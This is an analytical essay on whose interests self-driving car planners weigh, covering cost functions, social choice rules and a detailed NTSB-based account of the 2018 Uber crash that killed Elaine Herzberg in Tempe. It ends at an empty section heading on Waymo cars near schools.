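# Self-driving cars among pedestrians and human drivers: whose values count when they conflict

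## The people on the road, what they want, and how a car turns wants into motion

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software on board, perceives the road, predicts what others will do and controls the vehicle. Such cars work in mixed traffic, on streets where people also drive, walk or cycle. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, assume that traffic will stay mixed for the foreseeable future.

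Human drivers settle small conflicts all day, mostly by habit, when they decide whether to let someone cross, how closely to pass a bicycle, or whether to let another car in. Developers of self-driving cars make these decisions in advance, and every car in the fleet uses the same settings. Those settings favour some people over others, and people disagree about whose wishes they should serve.

Public argument has focused on unavoidable crashes, in which the car must strike one person or another. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argued that almost all driving involves choices that are subtler and just as difficult. The car's position in its lane, the room it leaves a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle in front all carry some small risk of a crash. Once these choices are written into software, he wrote, any imbalance in risk becomes an imbalance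 in actual crashes. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, had already argued that travel at a reasonable speed involves some risk even with perfect sensors, so the vehicle or its programmer must decide how much risk to accept and how to distribute it.

### The parties

The passenger wants to arrive soon, unhurt and without feeling sick. The pedestrian wants to cross, preferably without having to guess whether the car has noticed her. The cyclist wants room to the side. The driver behind wants the car in front to keep moving unless there is a visible reason to stop. Passengers in other autonomous cars want much the same as the first passenger, but their cars may run another company's software with other settings. The operating company sells rides and pays for crashes. The regulator answers to everybody on the street, including people who will never ride in one of these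 cars.

Most of the time these wishes are compatible. When they conflict, what's at stake is usually a few seconds or half a metre. A car that brakes early for someone at the kerb lets her cross but slightly delays its passenger and everyone behind. A car that leaves a cyclist plenty of room may have to enter the oncoming lane.

Some transfers of risk are hard to see. Goodall discusses a 2014 patent, by Dmitri Dolgov and Christopher Urmson, on positioning a car within its lane. With a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, the vehicle shifts away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. Goodall explains what is wrong here using the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between those who bear a risk,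 those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. The passenger both bears risk and benefits. The driver of the small car bears extra risk for no benefit and without being asked, while the company decides.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems in general. LaCroix's "shareholders" build, sell, regulate or use a system, and his "stakeholders" are the people it affects. The company, the regulator and the passenger are therefore shareholders in a self-driving car, while the pedestrian is a stakeholder. The groups overlap (a passenger becomes a pedestrian when she gets out), but LaCroix expects the most serious failures where they don't. On his account, a system can suit one party well and another badly, so it makes little sense to call a car aligned with human values without saying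 which humans.

Self-driving cars also affect people who aren't on the road. Dubljevic and colleagues had 19 experts weigh 13 harms and eight benefits of autonomous vehicles, including passenger deaths, time lost in traffic jams, streets that are worse for walking, drivers' lost jobs and the marginalisation of particular communities. The experts judged regulated deployment less harmful than either today's traffic or deployment left to companies. Most of the 19 also co-wrote the paper, so the results are a panel's considered opinion about other people's interests, not a survey of those people.

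### Perception, prediction, planning

An automated driving system (ADS) produces motion in three stages. Perception builds a picture of the surroundings from sensors such as cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible combinations of path and speed and picks one. A failure at any stage can be fatal, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

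Most of the information the planner receives is uncertain. In Goodall's illustration, the software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. Deciding whether the car should change lanes also requires judging how bad each possible outcome would be.

Such judgments enter as early as perception. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues propose guiding a lidar with a map of what a missed object would cost. The map prioritizes crosswalks because, they write, the "financial consequences" of missing a pedestrian far exceed those of overlooking a distant vehicle.

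Most of the weighing, though, happens in the planner's cost function, the formula that scores each path. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, describe a current one from Delft University of Technology. About ten times a second the planner varies its present steering and acceleration commands at random, simulates where each variant would take the car, and scores every resulting path. It then averages the variants, with the cheapest counting most. The car carries out only the first moment of the result before the calculation starts again. The score is a sum:

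*cost = w₁ × distance from the reference path + w₂ × deviation from the target speed + w₃ × steering angle + control effort + collision risk*

Control effort covers acceleration and rapid steering, each with its own weight. Collision risk rises with the probability of hitting any other road user, and once that probability passes 5%, a very large extra penalty nearly rules out the path.

The passenger's speed and comfort appear in several terms of this formula, but everyone outside the car appears only once, collectively, as a probability of collision. That term doesn't measure severity, so hitting a truck counts the same as hitting a child. The formula also leaves out the delay to a driver behind and the fright of someone at the kerb.

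Developers usually tune such weights offline by trial and leave them fixed, as Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note. Their own system lets the passenger change them by talking. A language model translates the passenger's remark into new weights, describes the change in plain words and waits for her consent, but the system has no way to ask people in other cars. "I am running super late, be super fast" produced a target speed of 15 metres per second, against 10 for "I'm feeling dizzy", and a much lower penalty on hard acceleration (3 instead of 7 on a ten-point scale). In that simulation, surrounding traffic kept the car's average speed nearly the same in both cases. In a test on a motorway-style ramp, the car hit a vehicle it was supposed to yield to. It was using weights generated from a description that said it had already merged and faced no immediate risk.

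Other research planners contain different terms, but their weights have similarly modest origins:

- The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) scores path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules.
- The developers behind *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) set four weights by hand, one of them for the risk from other traffic.
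- *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) starts from weights that its authors found empirically, for a planner on a modified golf car.
- *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) goes further than the rest and gives the other driver separate costs for safety, comfort and travel efficiency.

Developers can also let software learn the weights from driving data. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) reports that learned weights led to fewer planning errors than hand-tuned ones, but cautions that they may not be the weights human drivers apply. Speed, for instance, received a small weight partly because its term produces large numbers, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much people care about that factor.

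The weights these developers choose can affect pedestrians even if the developers never took a position on them. Suppose passengers complain of nausea and an engineer, thinking only about car sickness, raises the penalty on hard braking, so that paths with an abrupt stop score worse. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb unexpectedly, the car may then brake more softly and stop closer to her.

A Google patent that Goodall reproduces scores collisions and inconvenience on the same scale. In its example, a car waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and the software calculates whether to move into the left lane for a better view. It multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability, which is how formal analysis defines risk. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. The penalties for the four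 kinds of collision in the table total 6.5. Interference with a planned right turn has a magnitude of only 50 but is certain to happen, so its penalty is 50, more than that of all four collisions combined. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and that no car may ever have used them. Teller and Lombrozo's *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (2022), a later version of the patent, belongs to Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project.

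### Preferences, interests, rights and moral opinions

A cost function turns every consideration into the same type of number, which blurs important differences, such as the one between preferences and interests. A preference is something a person wants, as when a pedestrian wants to cross or a passenger wants to be on time. An interest is something that is good for a person whether or not she wants it. A child running after a ball has an interest in the car braking, even if she hasn't thought about cars.

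A right is a claim that others must respect even when doing so burdens them more than it benefits the holder. If the law gives a pedestrian priority at a marked crosswalk, she keeps it no matter how many drivers are in a hurry. Rights fit badly into a weighted sum because enough small delays will outweigh any finite weight given to a right. Designers can instead use strict priority, where a lower-ranked consideration counts only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one.

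A moral opinion is a view about how cars ought to treat people in general, and even someone who never goes near the street can hold one. The Moral Machine, an online survey, gathered such opinions about unavoidable crashes. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked about ordinary traffic. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position minimised the chance of any collision, and the researchers told participants to assume that a collision would kill everyone involved.

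On average, participants kept the car further from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car and leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a lone car passenger, but the difference just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death. That may be right, but the participants only imagined the risk, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they would want as passengers in a hurry than of what they think a car should do.

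### Standing, measurement, aggregation

Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Baum (2020) argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers who want an AI system to follow society's views must first decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

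Baum illustrates standing with a car that learns how to drive from its occupants. Driving faster saves them time, while driving slower saves energy and does less harm to the environment, which is better for almost everyone else. He cites a study in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13% per mile depending on their programming. Designers who have a car learn only from the people inside it deny standing to everyone outside, including future generations, although they may think of this as mere personalisation.

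To show how the method of measuring values affects the result, he gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on recordings of her driving would learn to speed, while one trained on her answers to a questionnaire about how she thinks she should drive would learn to save energy. Both methods are technically simple and either could be said to reveal her true view, so whoever chooses the method also decides how fast the car drives.

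The way people's values are measured can also deny some of them a say. Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgments of a representative sample could help build consensus. In their own study, they counted the judgments of only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants, those who answered two control questions correctly. This is sensible in research, but using the same filter to make rules for the street would exclude more than half of the people consulted, even though they cross roads too.

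Baum's main conclusion is that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because a system needs some answer to all three questions before it can learn anyone's views. This doesn't mean designers should have the last word. Himmelreich, a philosopher who wrote about crosswalks and traffic design for *The Conversation*, holds that these questions concern everyone in a city or society, so people there have to agree on the answers together.

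### One pedestrian, three rules

A pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving car that has another car behind it. The self-driving car can keep its speed, slow gently or brake hard. The numbers below are invented and represent each person's expected harm, including fear and lost time, so lower is better.

| | Pedestrian | Passenger | Following driver | Sum | Highest individual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
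| Keep speed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow gently | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

With the same people and the same costs, the car acts differently under each of three rules. Under majority vote it keeps its speed, because that is best for both the passenger and the following driver, who outvote the pedestrian. Under a rule that minimizes the total cost, it slows gently. The worst-off rule, also called maximin, picks the option whose highest individual cost is lowest. Here the car brakes hard, since nobody then bears more than 4. Some designers don't choose a single rule. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines costs for total risk, equality, the worst-off and responsibility in one weighted sum, but somebody still has to set the weights.

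If five cars follow instead of one, and each driver has the same costs as before, the lowest-sum rule switches to keeping speed, even though the pedestrian's danger is unchanged. Keeping speed totals 10, against 11 for slowing gently and 25 for braking hard. With four following drivers, keeping speed and slowing gently tie at 10. The worst-off rule still favors braking hard, because it ignores how many people share a cost. A car that counts only its passenger keeps its speed under every rule, so deciding who has standing can make the choice of rule irrelevant.

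Majority vote can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose the passenger likes slowing gently best, then keeping speed, then braking hard. The driver behind likes keeping speed best, then braking hard, then slowing gently, because she prefers one short stop to a long crawl. The pedestrian, as before, ranks braking hard first and keeping speed last. Braking hard now beats slowing gently by two votes to one, slowing gently beats keeping speed, and keeping speed beats braking hard. Baum discusses this kind of cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, and one way out of it, which is to ask people how strongly they feel about each option as well as how they rank them.

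The drawback of that remedy is that strengths, unlike rankings, need a common unit. A 10 for the pedestrian can be compared with a 4 for the passenger only if one unit of her harm equals one unit of his. In the original table with one following driver, doubling the pedestrian's numbers switches the lowest-sum choice to hard braking, and halving them switches the worst-off rule's choice to slowing gently. Neither change affects the majority vote. In a cost function, doubling her numbers has the same effect as doubling her weight, so an outsider who reads the finished formula cannot tell whether its developers thought her injuries were more serious or thought she was more important.

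Some people also refuse the comparison. Baum points to protected values, which their holders will not trade against anything. If one person holds that nobody may pollute beyond a certain amount and another that nobody may restrict how he drives, the strengths of their views are infinite and opposed, so their sum is undefined. Capping the strength of any view makes the sum possible but misrepresents both people's views.

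Even when everyone accepts a common unit, a total doesn't show who is harmed. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a thought experiment in which deaths on US public roads fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school crosswalk, hit by a speeding autonomous vehicle that has just run a red light. Judged by the total alone, that world is better than the present one because 30,000 fewer people die each year, but few parents would accept it.

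Governments nonetheless routinely use money to compare harms to different people. Goodall reports that in 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time saved at $13.30 per person. At those values, a stop that delays the passenger and five following drivers by five seconds each costs about 11 cents, and is worth making if it reduces the chance of a death by more than roughly one in 85 million. A car that priced time and lives this way would stop for almost anyone stepping off the kerb.

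Goodall accepts the method with reservations. The department's figure is for ranking safety improvements that prevent anticipated deaths, and he warns against applying it where a death is fairly certain. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as its loss becomes more likely. He also objects that treating all lives as equal, though seemingly fair, ignores how unequally people benefit from the risk they run. The pedestrian gains nothing when the passenger arrives five seconds earlier.

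## The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90, a large SUV, which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). It carried no passengers, but an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

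The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest public account of the crash. It includes details that developers usually don't publish, such as what the software assumed about pedestrians and how hard the car could brake for them.

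### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It accelerated from 35 to 44 mph as the speed limit rose to 45. Herzberg had left the median and was walking from the car's left to its right. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and had not yet reached the through lanes.

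The car's response then depended heavily on where the software predicted she would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software labeled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and most labels came with a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. To predict an object's movement, the software combined its goal with its tracking history, the positions already recorded for it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

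NTSB investigators reconstructed what followed from the car's recordings:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane |
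| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict this under any of the labels it gave her. It predicted that cars and bicycles would keep to their lanes and that unknown objects would stay where they were. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, the software still treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer make that manoeuvre.

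The software now registered an emergency and responded by suppressing braking for one second. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed a little before the collision, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

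### Who gained from each design choice and who bore its risk

Uber's software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported this for Bloomberg under a headline about a car that "wasn't programmed to spot jaywalkers". The headline is slightly too strong. According to the NTSB, the software could recognise a pedestrian anywhere, and if it had labelled Herzberg as one and kept that label, it might have projected her path across the road from her observed speed. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, so it did not project her path this way.

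NTSB gives no reason for the missing goal. Leaving it out probably made the ride smoother, since a car programmed to predict that everyone near the kerb will step out will slow down for many people who don't, which annoys its passengers and the drivers behind. The risk fell on people who cross between junctions, whom Uber left out of its software even though it knew about them. Its training course for operators covered jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. Operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely met people crossing midblock. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

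It's harder to see who benefited when the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The rule may have had a technical purpose, such as keeping a wrong label from distorting the next prediction, but it didn't make rides more comfortable or shorter. Of all the design choices, this one looks most like a plain mistake. If the software had kept her positions, it would have had several seconds of evidence that something was moving across the road.

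Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second pause, or "action suppression," because false alarms, in which the ADS detects a hazard that isn't there, could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take control.

A needless emergency stop can hurt the person inside and cause the driver behind to hit the car. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed sudden braking, so the figure is weak evidence about false alarms, but it does show that drivers behind the cars were at risk.

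Every automatic brake involves this choice between false alarms and missed pedestrians, and a short formula shows what it turns on. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the harm that braking would prevent if it is, and *F* the harm of a needless stop. Braking does less harm on average when

*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F / (F + M)*.

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once *p*, the probability that a pedestrian is in its path, passes about 0.1%. A developer who requires a much higher probability is giving more weight to avoiding needless stops, or less to protecting pedestrians, whether or not anyone at the company describes the choice that way.

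Waiting can still make sense if it will quickly show whether a hazard is real. In Tempe, though, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began, and it covered nearly 19 of them before the pause ended. Uber relied on the operator to intervene during that second, but the NTSB found that the car did not alert her when the pause began.

Uber also limited how hard the ADS could brake. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g), and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, could not exceed 5 m/s³. Tempe police calculated that the same car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. Gentler braking benefits the person inside and the driver behind, but it puts anyone in front of the car at greater risk.

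If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision once the pause was over, the car only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, so it braked more gently in the worst emergencies than in moderate ones. A situation counted as an emergency only if preventing a collision required more than the permitted braking, and another second at nearly full speed usually increased the braking required. So the car would brake to its limit after a pause only if something had changed in the meantime, for instance if the pedestrian had moved on or the software had found a different path.

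The NTSB does not say why Uber's system was designed not to brake hard when braking would only make a crash less severe. The most likely reason is again false alarms, since a collision that seems unavoidable may not be real. If it is real, the rule spares a following driver a sudden stop, but the car hits someone at a higher speed. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be reasonable in an experimental system, but criticised combining it with this rule, which left the operator as almost the only remaining protection.

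### Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled both whenever its own automated driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that Volvo's system and Uber's were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Disabling Volvo's system let Uber test its own without first solving these problems, but it removed a layer of protection for everyone in front of the car. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no rule by disabling it.

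Volvo later simulated how its system would have performed. Because nobody could reconstruct Herzberg's movements exactly, its engineers tried 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact, even if the driver did nothing. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

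Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. But outside tests support the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Another Volvo with the same generation of equipment had avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph in tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme. The NTSB concluded that Uber had, in some respects, replaced a better collision-avoidance system with a worse one.

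### How fast the car would have been going

A rough calculation shows how much Uber's braking rules mattered once the software had registered the emergency. The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 22.3 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed on reaching Herzberg would have been

*v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second*,

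or about 17 mph. At that speed the car has only a fifth of the energy it has at 39 mph.

This assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, that deceleration stays constant and that Herzberg is still in the same spot when the car arrives. But braking would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, and she might have taken another step in that time. The assumption about the brakes matters much more, because under Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², more time than the car had left.

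| Braking | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² immediately, from 1.2 seconds | 17 |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³, from 1.2 seconds | 23 |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³, from 1.2 seconds | 35 |
| 7 m/s² immediately, from the end of the pause | 37 |
| What happened | 39 |

Removing the pause alone would therefore have achieved little, because the rule against braking merely to soften a crash would still have let the car slow only gradually. If that rule had also been removed, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph because of the jerk limit, which sounds like a comfort setting but did as much harm as the better-known pause.

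By the same arithmetic, braking at 0.92 g would have stopped the car a metre or two short of her. That margin is too small to rely on, because brakes take time to reach full force. The NTSB estimated that a driver would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time.

Earlier recognition would have made hard braking unnecessary. When Herzberg entered the left through lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from where it hit her. Braking from there at less than 3 m/s², well within Uber's braking limits, would have stopped the car in time.

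### The operator

The operator, who was 44, had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NTSB investigators analysed video from the camera facing her and found that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. In the three minutes before the crash, she glanced there 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

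The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the automated driving system. But records showed no interaction with the tablet at the time.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The dashcam video, in which Herzberg emerges from darkness only about two seconds before impact, makes the street look darker than it was. When Tempe police re-enacted the scene at night, the officer driving could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that someone watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, allowing for the bend just before the crash site, where drivers tend not to look outside their own lane.

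Uber's policy forbade using a hand-held phone while driving. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe read "It can wait". Supervisors could check compliance by reviewing video from the inward-facing cameras, but rarely did so unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

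When the operator began training, each car carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. In autumn 2017, after introducing a tablet to make the recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator now sometimes had to look away from the road at the tablet, and no colleague was there to notice if she looked at another screen.

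People are poor at supervising machines that rarely fail. The NTSB cites research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring in which people's attention declined as automation became more reliable, an effect called automation complacency. The agency describes the operator's long distraction as typical of this effect. This doesn't excuse her, because she chose to play a show and knew the rule. But Uber relied on her attention as its main safeguard in an emergency, and arranged the work so that her attention was likely to lapse.

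### The road and the pedestrian

Herzberg crossed where Arizona law prohibited it. The state forbids pedestrians to cross between adjacent signalled junctions except at a marked crosswalk, and anyone crossing outside a crosswalk must yield to vehicles. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and the next was 2,700 feet to the south. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing.

The median also had brick paving in the shape of an X, which looked like a path. According to the NTSB, no established walkway linked it to the crosswalk at the northern end, and that stretch of the avenue had no sidewalks. In a 24-hour count a few months after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. Instead of relying on signs alone to deter crossing, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. It also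 made the signs visible from both sides.

Herzberg was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. About one second before impact, she looked over her right shoulder towards the car. The NTSB could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down for her. Blood tests showed a concentration of methamphetamine that the agency considered a strong indication of impairment, but it concluded only that drug use had "possibly" affected her perception and judgment.

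Arizona law gave vehicles priority over Herzberg where she was crossing, but it still required the driver to take due care to avoid hitting "any pedestrian on any roadway". When Uber's software predicted pedestrians' paths, it assigned the goal of crossing the road only to those near a crosswalk. Its predictions therefore reflected the priority rule but not the duty of care.

### Cause, blame and punishment

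The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her. Contributing factors at Uber were inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

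By law, the NTSB doesn't assign fault, and courts cannot use its reports in suits for damages. Still, the order in which it listed the causes of the crash resembles a ranking of blame, with the operator first and Uber, which designed her job, below her. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote a separate statement that called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised Uber, the operator and federal regulators. He acknowledged that some people might call his remarks about Herzberg victim-blaming, but said that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety.

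In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, after reviewing the case, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge the people who had chosen the braking limits, disabled Volvo's system and removed the second operator.

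Under the governor's executive orders, a company could test self-driving cars in Arizona without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan, as long as someone was in the car. Eight days after the crash, the governor suspended Uber's testing, but the NTSB noted in November 2019 that other companies could still test in the state as Uber had. The federal government asked developers for voluntary safety reports, which it didn't evaluate. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require and evaluate these reports, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plans before allowing it to test. Without such a review, Uber alone decided how much risk its testing could impose on people in Tempe.

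### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had reversed almost every choice described above. The NTSB reports that the software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the pause, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when this would only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's warning and emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency to prevent interference and agreeing with Volvo which system would have priority over the brakes.

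Uber also changed the work inside the car. Two people rode in front, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor. No one could spend more than four hours a shift in the driver's seat. Uber created a separate safety department and hired experienced people to run it. At first, it tested the cars on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

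Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. It told the NTSB that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Uber. The result shows that the car's sensors had collected enough data to save her. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber ran the test itself and its engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

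### A ranking of people or a failure of management

One can read the design as a ranking of people, even if nobody at Uber intended one. The best evidence is that nearly every choice shifted risk from the people in and behind the car to the people in front of it. The software assigned goals to road users who kept to the expected places but not to people crossing elsewhere, even though Uber trained its staff to watch for such pedestrians. When the software registered an emergency, Uber's rules put avoiding needless stops first and left the operator to protect the pedestrian.

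The braking rules, however, took no account of who was in the way. The car would also have delayed braking for a stationary truck, and when it delayed braking for Herzberg, the software had labelled her a bicycle. It never weighed her life against anyone's comfort. But the same rules put pedestrians at greater risk than drivers of other cars, who have a steel body and airbags around them.

The other reading is that Uber managed safety badly and no conflict of values was involved. The best evidence for this is how easily Herzberg could have been spared. Had the software predicted her path when she entered the left through lane, a moderate stop would have been enough, delaying the operator and any driver behind by a few seconds. Her interests and theirs came into serious conflict only because the car identified the danger so late. Discarding the tracking history was one reason for the lateness,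 and it benefited nobody. The car's factory-installed automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, could probably have prevented her death.

Uber's organisation also fits this reading. According to the NTSB, the Advanced Technologies Group had a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. It relied on a list of company values that began "We do the right thing. Period." Beene and Levin quote Uber's response that it had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan. Since nobody's sole job was to consider pedestrians, it seems unlikely that Uber had deliberately decided where they ranked among its priorities.

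Mismanagement explains the crash better than a deliberate ranking of people's interests does. But some of that mismanagement traded pedestrians' safety for Uber's benefit. Uber removed the second operator from each car so that it could run more cars. After the crash, it restored that protection by paying for two employees in every car, and it also ran the cars more slowly and over shorter distances. Until then, Uber had kept the savings, while pedestrians faced extra risk without sharing in the benefit or having a say in the decision.

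A competent safety manager would have listed jaywalkers among the hazards and had the tracking fault repaired. But she would still have had to decide how many needless hard stops to accept for each pedestrian the car correctly braked for, a number no safety procedure specifies. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the pause, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45. The trade-off might have been quite different at the speed the car was going when it killed Herzberg.

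## Waymo cars near schools, 2025 and 2026

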